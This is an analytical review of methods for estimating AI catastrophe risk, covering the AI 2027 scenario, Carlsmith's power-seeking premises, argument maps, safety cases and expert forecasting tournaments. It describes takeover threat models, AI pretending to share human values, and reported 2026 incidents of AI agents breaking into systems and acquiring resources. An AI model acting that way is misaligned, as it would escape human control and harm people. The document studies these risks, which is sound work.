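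A better test is whether the story predicted events that a rival account didn't. AI Futures Project compares its scenario's record with a 2025 survey of forecasters, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses. Respondents also overestimated the year-end score on the software test (88%, against an actual 81%), and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The scenario's record is therefore respectable, but many people who didn't share its view of the danger could have made similar predictions.

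None of these results favours one ending over the other, because both endings follow the same story until late 2027. Everything the authors predicted for 2025 and 2026 is equally probable whether people survive or not. A good record can be evidence that we will reach the committee's decision, but not evidence of what would happen afterwards. The authors describe their forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends.

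### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors have also changed their predicted dates several times. The table shows their median estimates of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the story, and a new model |
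| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in AI coding |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By spring 2026 the group was moving its forecasts earlier again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions that AI agents had become much more useful to programmers and more popular with them.

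A larger change came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

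Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of such a large speed-up at under 4%, even with the most aggressive version of their model. They concluded that the model was wrong but couldn't say exactly why. A model that misses by this much over three months is a poor basis for confidence in any date. By the test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to markets, frequent reversals can also be a sign that people are overreacting to news, but one reversal after a surprising measurement is not enough to show this.

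Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding on how far AI speeds up AI research but objects to how the scenario uses it. People who expect slower change often agree that AI will speed up AI research, but argue that a lack of data from other fields will then hold AI back. METR's report doesn't address that disagreement. The scenario goes from automated research to superintelligence within a year, so it depends on the step that Tadepalli disputes.

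### Pinker's disbelief

Pinker puts the story's extinction passage under the heading "Really? Really?" and adds that it is "not just a thought experiment", since Alexander gives extinction a substantial probability. He notes that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was only about six weeks away, and jokes that their medians were "mercifully" longer. That was their most likely year for building the AI, and in the story people die in 2030, but a hurried reader might think the authors expected extinction within weeks or months.

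Pinker is right that the chemical spray is hard to believe, but a story that contained only likely events would be hard to believe too. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. An author who always picks the most likely event for each month will never include a strange one, but the chance of five years passing without one is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. A realistic story therefore needs some strange events, even though each particular one is improbable. Lifland admits that including them makes the story easier to criticize.

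Pinker also calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. The complaint is reasonable for estimates of extinction, which nobody can score, but less so for the story's predictions of revenue and test scores. The authors don't appear to have replied to his essay by early December 2026. Alexander wrote his open letter in October, before the essay came out.

### titotal's criticism of the model

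In 2025 the blogger titotal made a more technical criticism of the model the authors had published to support their dates. One of its two versions used METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can finish with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Much of the dispute was over whether this length grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, or superexponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last.

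Suppose the first doubling takes five months and AI needs ten doublings to automate coding. If every doubling takes five months, that will take 50 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it will take only

5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 = 33 months

Now suppose AI is worse than we thought and needs twelve doublings. At a steady pace the wait grows by ten months, but with shrinking intervals it grows by only about three, and even infinitely many doublings would take just 50 months. Once someone assumes shrinking intervals, facts about how good AI is today hardly affect the date. The AI Futures Project now says that people strongly disagree about the shape of this curve and that the choice of curve can lead to vastly different predictions.

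The authors accepted several of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent a typical run of their model, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and adjusted the model. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. But he thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work in general, and he rejects nearly all the arguments that it has little value.

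The model's predictions for 2025 were more accurate than this criticism might lead readers to expect, though a forecast can be accurate for a year even if the reasons for it are weak. On METR's measure, AI's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path for the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph.

The model may also have had little influence on the story's date. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, well before the model existed, and an early version of the argument behind the model persuaded him to move to 2028. The mistakes titotal found therefore weaken the published case for 2027 more than they weaken Kokotajlo's original reasons. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass human coders as the other forecasters did, but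 the story does not mention this disagreement.

### What a story can reveal

A short argument for catastrophe can leave out how an AI that "gains control" would keep the electricity on afterwards. *AI 2027* had to explain this, so it gives the AI two years to build factories and robots that can run without people. Spelling this out gives critics a premise to dispute, and Pinker does argue that AI's dependence on people protects us.

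Writing out the dates also exposed a weakness in the story. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, asked why a superintelligent AI would wait two years to take over, a question nobody could have asked about the short argument. Lifland conceded that it might be odd for the AI to be sure that people wouldn't regain control but unsure that it could survive without them, and said the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

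The authors found another gap when they tried to write a happy ending. They wanted to give people much longer to make AI safe, but couldn't think of a realistic way for governments to allow the delay. They settled for a pause of a few months that happens to be enough, and Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should. Finding this gap in the argument for safety was useful, but it shows only what a few authors could imagine. They may have overlooked ways for governments to cooperate.

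Stories can also help planners notice outcomes that a single number leaves out. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenarios. Planners at a large mainframe computer company had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about what form that power would take. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because customers could get their computing from laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. Harford says the planners should have "hired a science-fiction writer".

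A probability of AI catastrophe has the same limitation. Two governments could agree on 10% and still need different precautions, because one expects AI to seize power and the other expects terrorists to misuse it. But the mainframe example supports considering several futures, not believing any one of them. A science-fiction writer might have told the company to prepare for household robots. The example is also a single case that Harford and van der Heijden chose with hindsight, so it can't show how often companies that write scenarios do better.

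This defence works only if readers treat the story as a list of questions, but its writers also wanted it to persuade. Lifland says a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument, and he credits much of the story's success to Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Given how plausible causes affected people's judgments in the experiments on scenario detail, a well-written scenario can make its readers too confident even while it helps its writers find mistakes.

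### Readers and officials

*AI 2027* reached many people. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) covered it in the week it appeared, and Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed it on a law and policy podcast less than two weeks later, in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*. Yoshua Bengio recommended it. Lifland estimates that it got more attention than in 90% of the outcomes he would have expected. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. By then, however, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the scenario may not have been why he was invited.

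There is much less evidence that it changed what people believe. Lifland thinks many readers took rapid progress more seriously after reading it, and that some entered AI safety because of it. He was disappointed that few wrote good alternative scenarios, which the authors had offered prizes for. These are his impressions, and nobody seems to have measured readers' estimates before and after. When many commentators brought their dates forward in November 2026, they were responding to METR's report, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Having read the scenario may have made some of them quicker to accept the report, but that is a guess.

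Researchers could randomly assign people to read the story with only the race ending or only the slowdown ending, then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is. Both groups would see the same forecasts and observed facts, so if the race-ending group gave much higher estimates, most of the difference would be unearned persuasiveness. Researchers could run this experiment without first agreeing on how strong the evidence is.

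### A slower future

The best-known rival account, "AI as Normal Technology", also appeared in April 2025. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They expect people to remain in control throughout.

This account draws on a real precedent, the decades that factories needed to reorganise around electric motors. But electric motors were never used to design their successors, so their history doesn't show how quickly companies will adopt AI that is. Like the invasion of Poland in the forecasting experiment, the factory example gives the outcome a plausible cause. Because the example is also real, readers may feel that the outcome has more support than it does.

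The slower account is harder to test, because it has few dated milestones and its timescale of "decades" is imprecise. China's failure to centralise its research fits the account well. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue fits it less well, though people can buy a product long before they reorganise their work around it. METR's finding needn't count against the account either, for the reason Tadepalli gives. This defence is fair, but anyone who uses it should say what would count against the account. One candidate is hospitals and power companies letting AI make important decisions unsupervised within a year or two of its becoming able to.

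In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint article agreeing that AI will be a normal technology until much stronger systems arrive, and that such systems wouldn't be normal if they came soon. If so, both sides expected 2025 and most of 2026 to be as ordinary as they were, and neither can cite them as evidence that it was right. The accounts differ most about what happens once AI can do nearly all of its own research, which *AI 2027* now forecasts within about a year.

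## Argument maps and premise-by-premise estimates

A scenario describes one future as a connected story, and readers have to work out which parts the conclusion depends on. An argument map lists those parts separately, usually in a diagram with a claim in each box and lines showing which claims support or oppose others. According to *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015), the method dates from the nineteenth century but became popular only after software made the diagrams easy to draw and change.

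*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a course in which students learned a few simple rules for mapping arguments. Claims that support the conclusion only in combination form one reason, while claims that support it independently are separate reasons. Objections follow the same rules. If the argument needs an unstated premise, the student adds it with a dashed border.

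We map the short argument for catastrophe by starting from its conclusion, that AI will gain control and use it in terrible ways, and repeatedly asking what else has to be true. This gives seven premises, three of which the short argument leaves out.

| Premise | Stated? | A reason for it | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at whatever gives power | Yes | Models keep improving | It may stay bad at something it needs |
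| It makes plans to achieve goals | No | Such AI is more useful | Simpler tools may do most jobs |
| Its goals conflict with ours | Yes | Developers can't choose its goals directly | Goals close to ours may be good enough |
| It tries to take control | No | Power helps with most goals | For most goals, a takeover may cost too much |
| It succeeds | Yes | People dominate other species | People with AI tools may be a match for it |
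| People never regain control | No | It could copy itself widely | It may depend on people for chips and electricity |
| The result is terrible | Yes | Few goals leave room for people | Keeping people alive would cost it little |

All seven premises have to be true for this route to end in catastrophe. Other routes, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen, go on the map as separate reasons, each with its own premises. If the main route has a 5% chance and two other independent routes have 2% each, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 9%.

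A map also shows how much an objection weakens the argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to mathematical results that seem to imply that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If the challenges succeed, the fourth premise loses one source of support but keeps others, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acquired resources.

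### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises about the years up to 2070, assuming each time that all the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
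| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that give power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect the world | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
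| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach.

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, partly because developers need AI to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, rather than in every imaginable one, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems beforehand. For the fourth, he thought that careless developers would put pressure on careful ones, but that smaller accidents might prompt people to act before a larger one. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from humanity losing power for good.

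Carlsmith did not treat his original figure as precise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and trying low and high values for the premises gave him totals from about 1% to 40%. He said he would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to over 10%.

Modest changes to a few premises can have a large effect. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's other figures but raises the third, fourth and fifth premises from 40%, 65% and 40% to 70%, 85% and 70%. The product is then

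0.65 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.21

The risk is four times as high, although raising the estimate for any one of the three premises alone would have less than doubled it. If someone else lowers the same three estimates to 20%, 45% and 20%, the product falls to 0.9%. These premises all concern AI that nobody has built yet, so it would be hard to show that either person's estimates were unreasonable.

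### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, including Soares, who published his review with Carlsmith's replies as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate forecasts, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises.

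| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, planning AI is feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
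| Overall estimate | 5% | Over 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's, but they found the first three premises more likely than he did. Their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with his 21%. Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% chance of catastrophe if all three are true, while theirs imply 0.5%. So the superforecasters were more inclined than he was to expect AI that is hard to make safe, but much more confident that people would contain it, which the totals alone don't show.

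(The superforecasters' premises multiply to 0.2% and not 1% partly because medians don't multiply neatly. Suppose three people give two premises 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and those multiply to 1%, but the three people's own totals are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%.)

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed mostly about the later premises, and their exchange shows one reason why. Soares doubted that a disaster short of extinction would make governments act, because the coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion and he expected the world to do little to prevent the next one. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had changed how people reacted to nuclear power. Both analogies are evidence about how societies respond to disasters, but neither shows how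 often societies respond well.

Disagreements about how the world works may be typical of this debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into premises and looks for the disagreements at the root of the others. For existential risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, compared with 29% of all premises. Another 26% were about forecasts, compared with 11% of all premises. Looking up more facts about current AI would not directly settle either kind.

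### Does splitting an event make it seem unlikely?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces too low an estimate. People want to sound reasonably uncertain, so they avoid giving any step a very high probability. If they give each step about 50%, three steps produce 12.5% and six produce 1.6%, whatever the event is. Soares calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those figures.

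The mistake is easiest to make when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies are competent, in which case each of six steps towards disaster has a 20% chance. If they are incompetent, each step has an 80% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 50% chance, and someone who multiplies those figures gets 1.6%. But the right answer is

0.5 × 0.2⁶ + 0.5 × 0.8⁶ = 0.13

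The chance is eight times as high because early failures are evidence of incompetence, which makes later failures more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this, since each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But it is hard to judge the chance of a sixth bad surprise as though the first five had already happened. Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. Getting through the early stages was a sign that Trump was a strong candidate and would get through the rest.

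Soares also objects that multiplying premises leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome. He thinks the answer can depend on which outcome is divided into steps. For example, someone could say that humanity survives only if it has 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are careful. At 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith had tried rewording his premises positively, as "we'll be fine" instead of "we're doomed", but in that version people survive if any one of six things goes well, so each step still lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe.

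Carlsmith replied that some events really do require many things to happen. In his example, multiplying probabilities doesn't underestimate the chance that you will win the lottery and, soon afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The task is to find out how many separate things an outcome requires, and he thinks a catastrophe of this type requires at least three: powerful AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail. He also doubted that the routes he had left out made up half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would less than double his 5% estimate, so they can't explain much of the gap between it and Soares's 77%.

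He also had a good answer to the argument about survival. That argument gives 22.5% only if people need all three advantages to survive. If they would still have a 20% chance without the full set, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%. The three advantages may also have a common cause, which would raise the figure further, as it did for the six steps towards disaster.

A little evidence suggests that the number of premises affects the estimate. Soares gave 77% using a version with three premises. He guessed that he would get less with six, and he did, although he knew about the fallacy. But he was only one person making quick estimates to the nearest 5%. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, but this is weak evidence against an effect because he had tried to keep them consistent.

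A longer list can also raise an estimate, as support theory predicts, if its items are alternative ways for an event to happen. Someone who gives 50% to each of six required steps gets 1.6%, but someone who gives 5% to each of six independent routes gets 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Neither 50% for a step nor 5% for a route sounds extreme, so an author can list routes to get a high number or steps to get a low one. Safety likewise looks unlikely when described as a list of precautions that must all work, and likely when described as a list of chances to stop a disaster. An author can check for this effect by estimating each outcome both ways. If the chances of catastrophe and of survival add up to much more or less than 100%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

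Using fewer premises doesn't avoid the problem. Carlsmith points out that a very short argument can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold, and a direct guess at the conclusion's probability hides all of them.

### Gaps that a map reveals

Numbers can make an argument look complete even when there are gaps between its premises. In "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", Grace looks for such gaps in the argument, which she divides into three parts: superhuman AI will probably be directed at goals, those goals will probably be terrible for us, and AI with terrible goals will probably take control of the future.

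One gap is that "goal-directed" can change meaning between the first part and the second. An AI that always does whatever best achieves its aim has a reason to seize every resource it can, but companies may want something much weaker. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed reactions, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied. The reasons to expect companies to build goal-directed AI may apply only to this weaker kind, while the reasons to fear it apply to the stronger kind, so two boxes on an argument map could both contain the term without supporting each other.

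She also questions how close AI's goals have to be to ours. People who worry about small errors have argued that human values are fragile, because a future without boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks terribly wrong, but AI trained on photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose, a mistake people make when they draw from memory. The comparison shows that training can capture a complicated pattern quite accurately. But an AI could still understand our values perfectly well and only pretend to share them, and Grace accepts that this would make the error arbitrarily large.

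Another gap is in the comparison with other species. Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and cooperate, so a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get water while an average American today can order drinks from other continents. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person may therefore be far less powerful than a society. However, Grace's best guess is that AI will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, which would make this gap matter little.

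Her most general test is to replace "AI" with "corporations" in the argument. Companies pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, but few people expect them to end humanity. If the argument seems to work equally well for companies, it must be missing a premise that distinguishes AI from them. Two likely differences are that companies consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate, and that companies aren't clever enough. We can test the argument for safety the same way. "Engineers have made earlier dangerous technologies safe, so they will make nuclear weapons safe" isn't convincing, because people build nuclear weapons to be dangerous and rivals compete to have them. So the argument for safety needs a premise about what AI's developers want and how hard they are competing.

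Grace describes what the world would look like if each gap mattered, and some of these descriptions can now be checked. In one, people mostly want AI that transforms an input without pursuing a goal, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. The claim about demand now looks doubtful, since companies compete to sell agents. In another, AI systems pursue ordinary aims and rarely do anything shocking, which doesn't fit the incidents of 2026 well. Nobody can yet check the descriptions of AI far more capable than people. Grace concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

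### Bigger maps

A list of six premises can't easily show that one uncertainty affects several of them. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to build a map that shows such connections. The project started with a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. It added a literature review and conversations with experts, and turned the result into software that can take probabilities as inputs. The map covers how machines might reach human ability, how quickly progress might speed up, how training might produce unintended goals, and how much safety research could help.

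In a map like this, the speed of progress can affect both the chance that researchers solve the technical problem and the chance that governments react in time. If a user enters a faster speed, both chances change together, which avoids the mistake of treating them as independent. But the user also has to estimate how strongly each part affects the others, and these estimates are judgments too. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the project's introduction, calls the published model preliminary.

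The choice of premises also depends on who makes the map. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with separate claims that AI will develop goals that conflict with ours and that it will seek power to achieve them. It adds a claim that some AI will know whether it is in training or in use. Separating the claims makes it easier to look for evidence on each, but Soares's objection applies again if someone multiplies probabilities for the longer list.

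### Confidence in safety cases

The same arithmetic applies when AI developers argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this AI does not pose unacceptable risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case for the claim that an AI model couldn't help people carry out serious cyberattacks. This main claim depends on two others: that the model wouldn't make attackers more effective at conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims and evidence support these.

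Barrett and colleagues took a small part of the case, with seven components that all have to hold, and calculated how sure a developer must be of each one to be 95% sure of all seven together. One of their two methods multiplies the probabilities, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Multiplying | Adding up the doubts |
|---|---|---|
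| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

Multiplying the confidence in each component gives the right overall confidence only if the components are independent. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives the lowest possible overall confidence, however the components are related. With seven components, both methods require 99.3% confidence in each, which Barrett and colleagues think developers would find very hard to justify for claims about the future. A full safety case has many more than seven components.

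The chance of harm may be lower than the remaining doubt about a safety case, since the model may be harmless even if one component of the case fails. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might reduce that doubt, much as adding other routes to catastrophe raises a risk estimate. Soares's objection to Carlsmith, if correct, suggests that developers may also put too little confidence in the later parts of a safety case. Anyone who trusts Carlsmith's multiplication should be wary of a safety case with many steps that are each only likely.

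Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities for individual components by having language models act as a panel of experts. Outsiders can reproduce these estimates more easily, but they may also reproduce the same mistakes. The researchers found it hard to quantify confidence reliably at all, though trying to do so could improve the safety case. Their method also has outsiders look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, and gives priority to those that could most damage the case and would take the least work to address. Developers can use this part of the method even if they don't trust any of the probabilities.

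### Does mapping make people reason better?

Most of the evidence comes from university courses. Van Gelder, whose project at the University of Melbourne developed mapping software, combined 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course based on argument mapping. Their scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive practice. Other research had found gains of about 0.11 from a semester of university and 0.34 from teaching critical thinking in general.

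But these comparisons are across studies with different students and tests, and by 2015 nobody had run a large randomised trial. Studies without a control group may also overstate the benefit. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) reports a review of critical-thinking teaching in which the average effect was 0.39 in studies without a control group and 0.30 in true experiments. If mapping studies overstate the benefit by a similar amount, most of mapping's advantage would remain.

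Over several years, Cullen and colleagues compared 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers with a control group of 56 who did not. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control group by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Separately, a grader scored 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a lecture course, without knowing who had taken the seminar. The seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, though with so few essays the true difference could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

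The students weren't randomly assigned, although many in the control group had wanted to take the seminar and couldn't get a place. The seminar students also spent over five hours a week on exercises and got detailed feedback, while the control group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagrams.

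A smaller trial suggests that other methods may work too. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* compared 81 psychology students who learned to map arguments, learned to write outlines, or had no training. After eight weeks, both trained groups did better than the untrained group at inductive reasoning. The mapping group also outperformed the untrained group at evaluating arguments, and the outlining group outperformed it at analysis. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice in separating an argument into parts, whether or not students draw a map.

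None of these studies measured whether mapping makes forecasts more accurate or protects people from persuasive but weak arguments. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012) tested memory and comprehension in three experiments comparing maps with outlines, summaries and plain text. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education, 26 of which had fewer than 50 participants. The outcomes it lists are mainly test scores, essays and the maps themselves, and none measures forecasting.

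The law school questions come closest, since many of them ask for the flaw in a short argument. But students answering those questions know there is a flaw to find, unlike someone listening to a confident speaker. The correct answers also depend only on the text, so a student could become very good at the test and still have no idea whether to give Carlsmith's fifth premise 5%, 40% or 95%.

A map could make a weak argument more convincing. Boxes, arrows and percentages give readers the feeling of clarity that Nguyen warns about, and a neat diagram may suggest more research than went into it. Researchers could test this with the decoy from AI Impacts' poll, which presented AI's contribution to music as a reason to fear extinction. They would show some people the decoy as ordinary text and others the same claims as a map, with the missing premise in a dashed box. If mapping helps people resist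 weak arguments, those who see the map should raise their estimates less. They would also need to test a map without the dashed box to find out whether people are responding to the missing premise or just to the diagram.

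## Structured expert elicitation and forecasting tournaments

An argument map can show that two people disagree about one premise, but not what probability they should give it. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise of his argument 40%, while the superforecasters who judged the same argument gave it 5%.

In structured expert elicitation, researchers decide beforehand how experts will give, discuss and combine their estimates, to try to get better ones. Forecasting tournaments also score participants on their accuracy. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that people making decisions about complex problems already rely on forecasts, even if they never state them. Critics can at least check a forecast that is stated explicitly.

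### The IDEA protocol

One well-tested procedure is IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it.

| Step | What happens | Errors it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Experts research each question alone and give a private range and best guess | Copying other people, anchoring on a first number, overconfidence |
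| Discuss | Experts see everyone's estimates, question the evidence, and find out who read the question differently | Ambiguous wording, overlooked evidence |
| Estimate | Experts give a second private estimate | Groupthink |
| Aggregate | An analyst combines the estimates mathematically | One person's mistakes, or one person dominating the result |

The organisers first recruit a varied group of experts and write questions that specify the place, date and units. For a quantity, such as the number of turtles stranded on a coast next year, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they are that the range contains the true value. Experts give the extremes first so that they don't anchor on their best guess. When the question asks for a probability, they skip the confidence rating, because people find it hard to say how sure they are about a probability.

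The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose someone's best guess is 40 turtles and they are 50% sure that the number is between 20 and 60. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst can multiply each distance from the best guess by 80/50, which gives 8 to 72.

The discussion is meant to help experts answer the same question, not to make them agree. For example, two experts who give 2% and 30% for "AI catastrophe" may discover that one meant extinction and the other included a very expensive cyberattack.

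Averaging experts' guesses helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 turtles are stranded and three experts guess 40, 70 and 90, their errors average 20, but the average of their guesses is 67, which is off by only 7. If they guess 70, 80 and 90, their errors still average 20, but the average guess is also off by 20 because all three guesses are too high.

Averaging therefore can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose 30% of the variance in each expert's error comes from a common source, such as a book they have all read, and the rest is independent. With 100 experts,

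variance of the average = variance for one expert × (0.3 + 0.7/100) = 0.307 × variance for one expert

Three fully independent experts would reduce the variance to a third of its original size, so the 100 experts are only slightly better than those three.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, including one on turtle strandings and one on the density of a coral-eating starfish. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and scored their answers when the data arrived. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who revised a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's ranges, which were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, did so 69% of the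 time in the first round and 77% in the second. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted performance.

Every group discussed its answers, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again rather than from the discussion. The correct answers also became known fairly soon, and scientists had years of data on turtles, starfish and water temperature. No such test has involved an unprecedented event.

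IDEA also depends on who agrees to take part. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) warn researchers studying rare diseases that experts who are eager to participate may have stronger opinions than those who aren't. They advise recording why people decline. A panel on AI could lose people from both ends of the debate, because someone who thinks the danger is silly or that disaster is certain may not want to spend hours estimating the risk.

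### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and later exchanged arguments with people from the other group.

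Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the participants, so the organisers also asked them to predict other people's forecasts and scored those predictions. This gives participants a reason to think hard about distant events, but it measures how well they know one another's opinions, so if everyone makes the same mistake, the best score goes to whoever predicts it.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Months of argument, with rewards for persuading people, did little to bring the groups' forecasts closer together.

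So these arguments didn't strongly affect informed people who also heard the replies. That counts against the idea that a coherent case for catastrophe persuades almost anyone, and equally against the idea that a reassuring appeal to history does. But many participants had probably heard the main arguments before.

The way a question is asked can change people's estimates much more than months of argument. The tournament's organisers also asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Others saw examples of very rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

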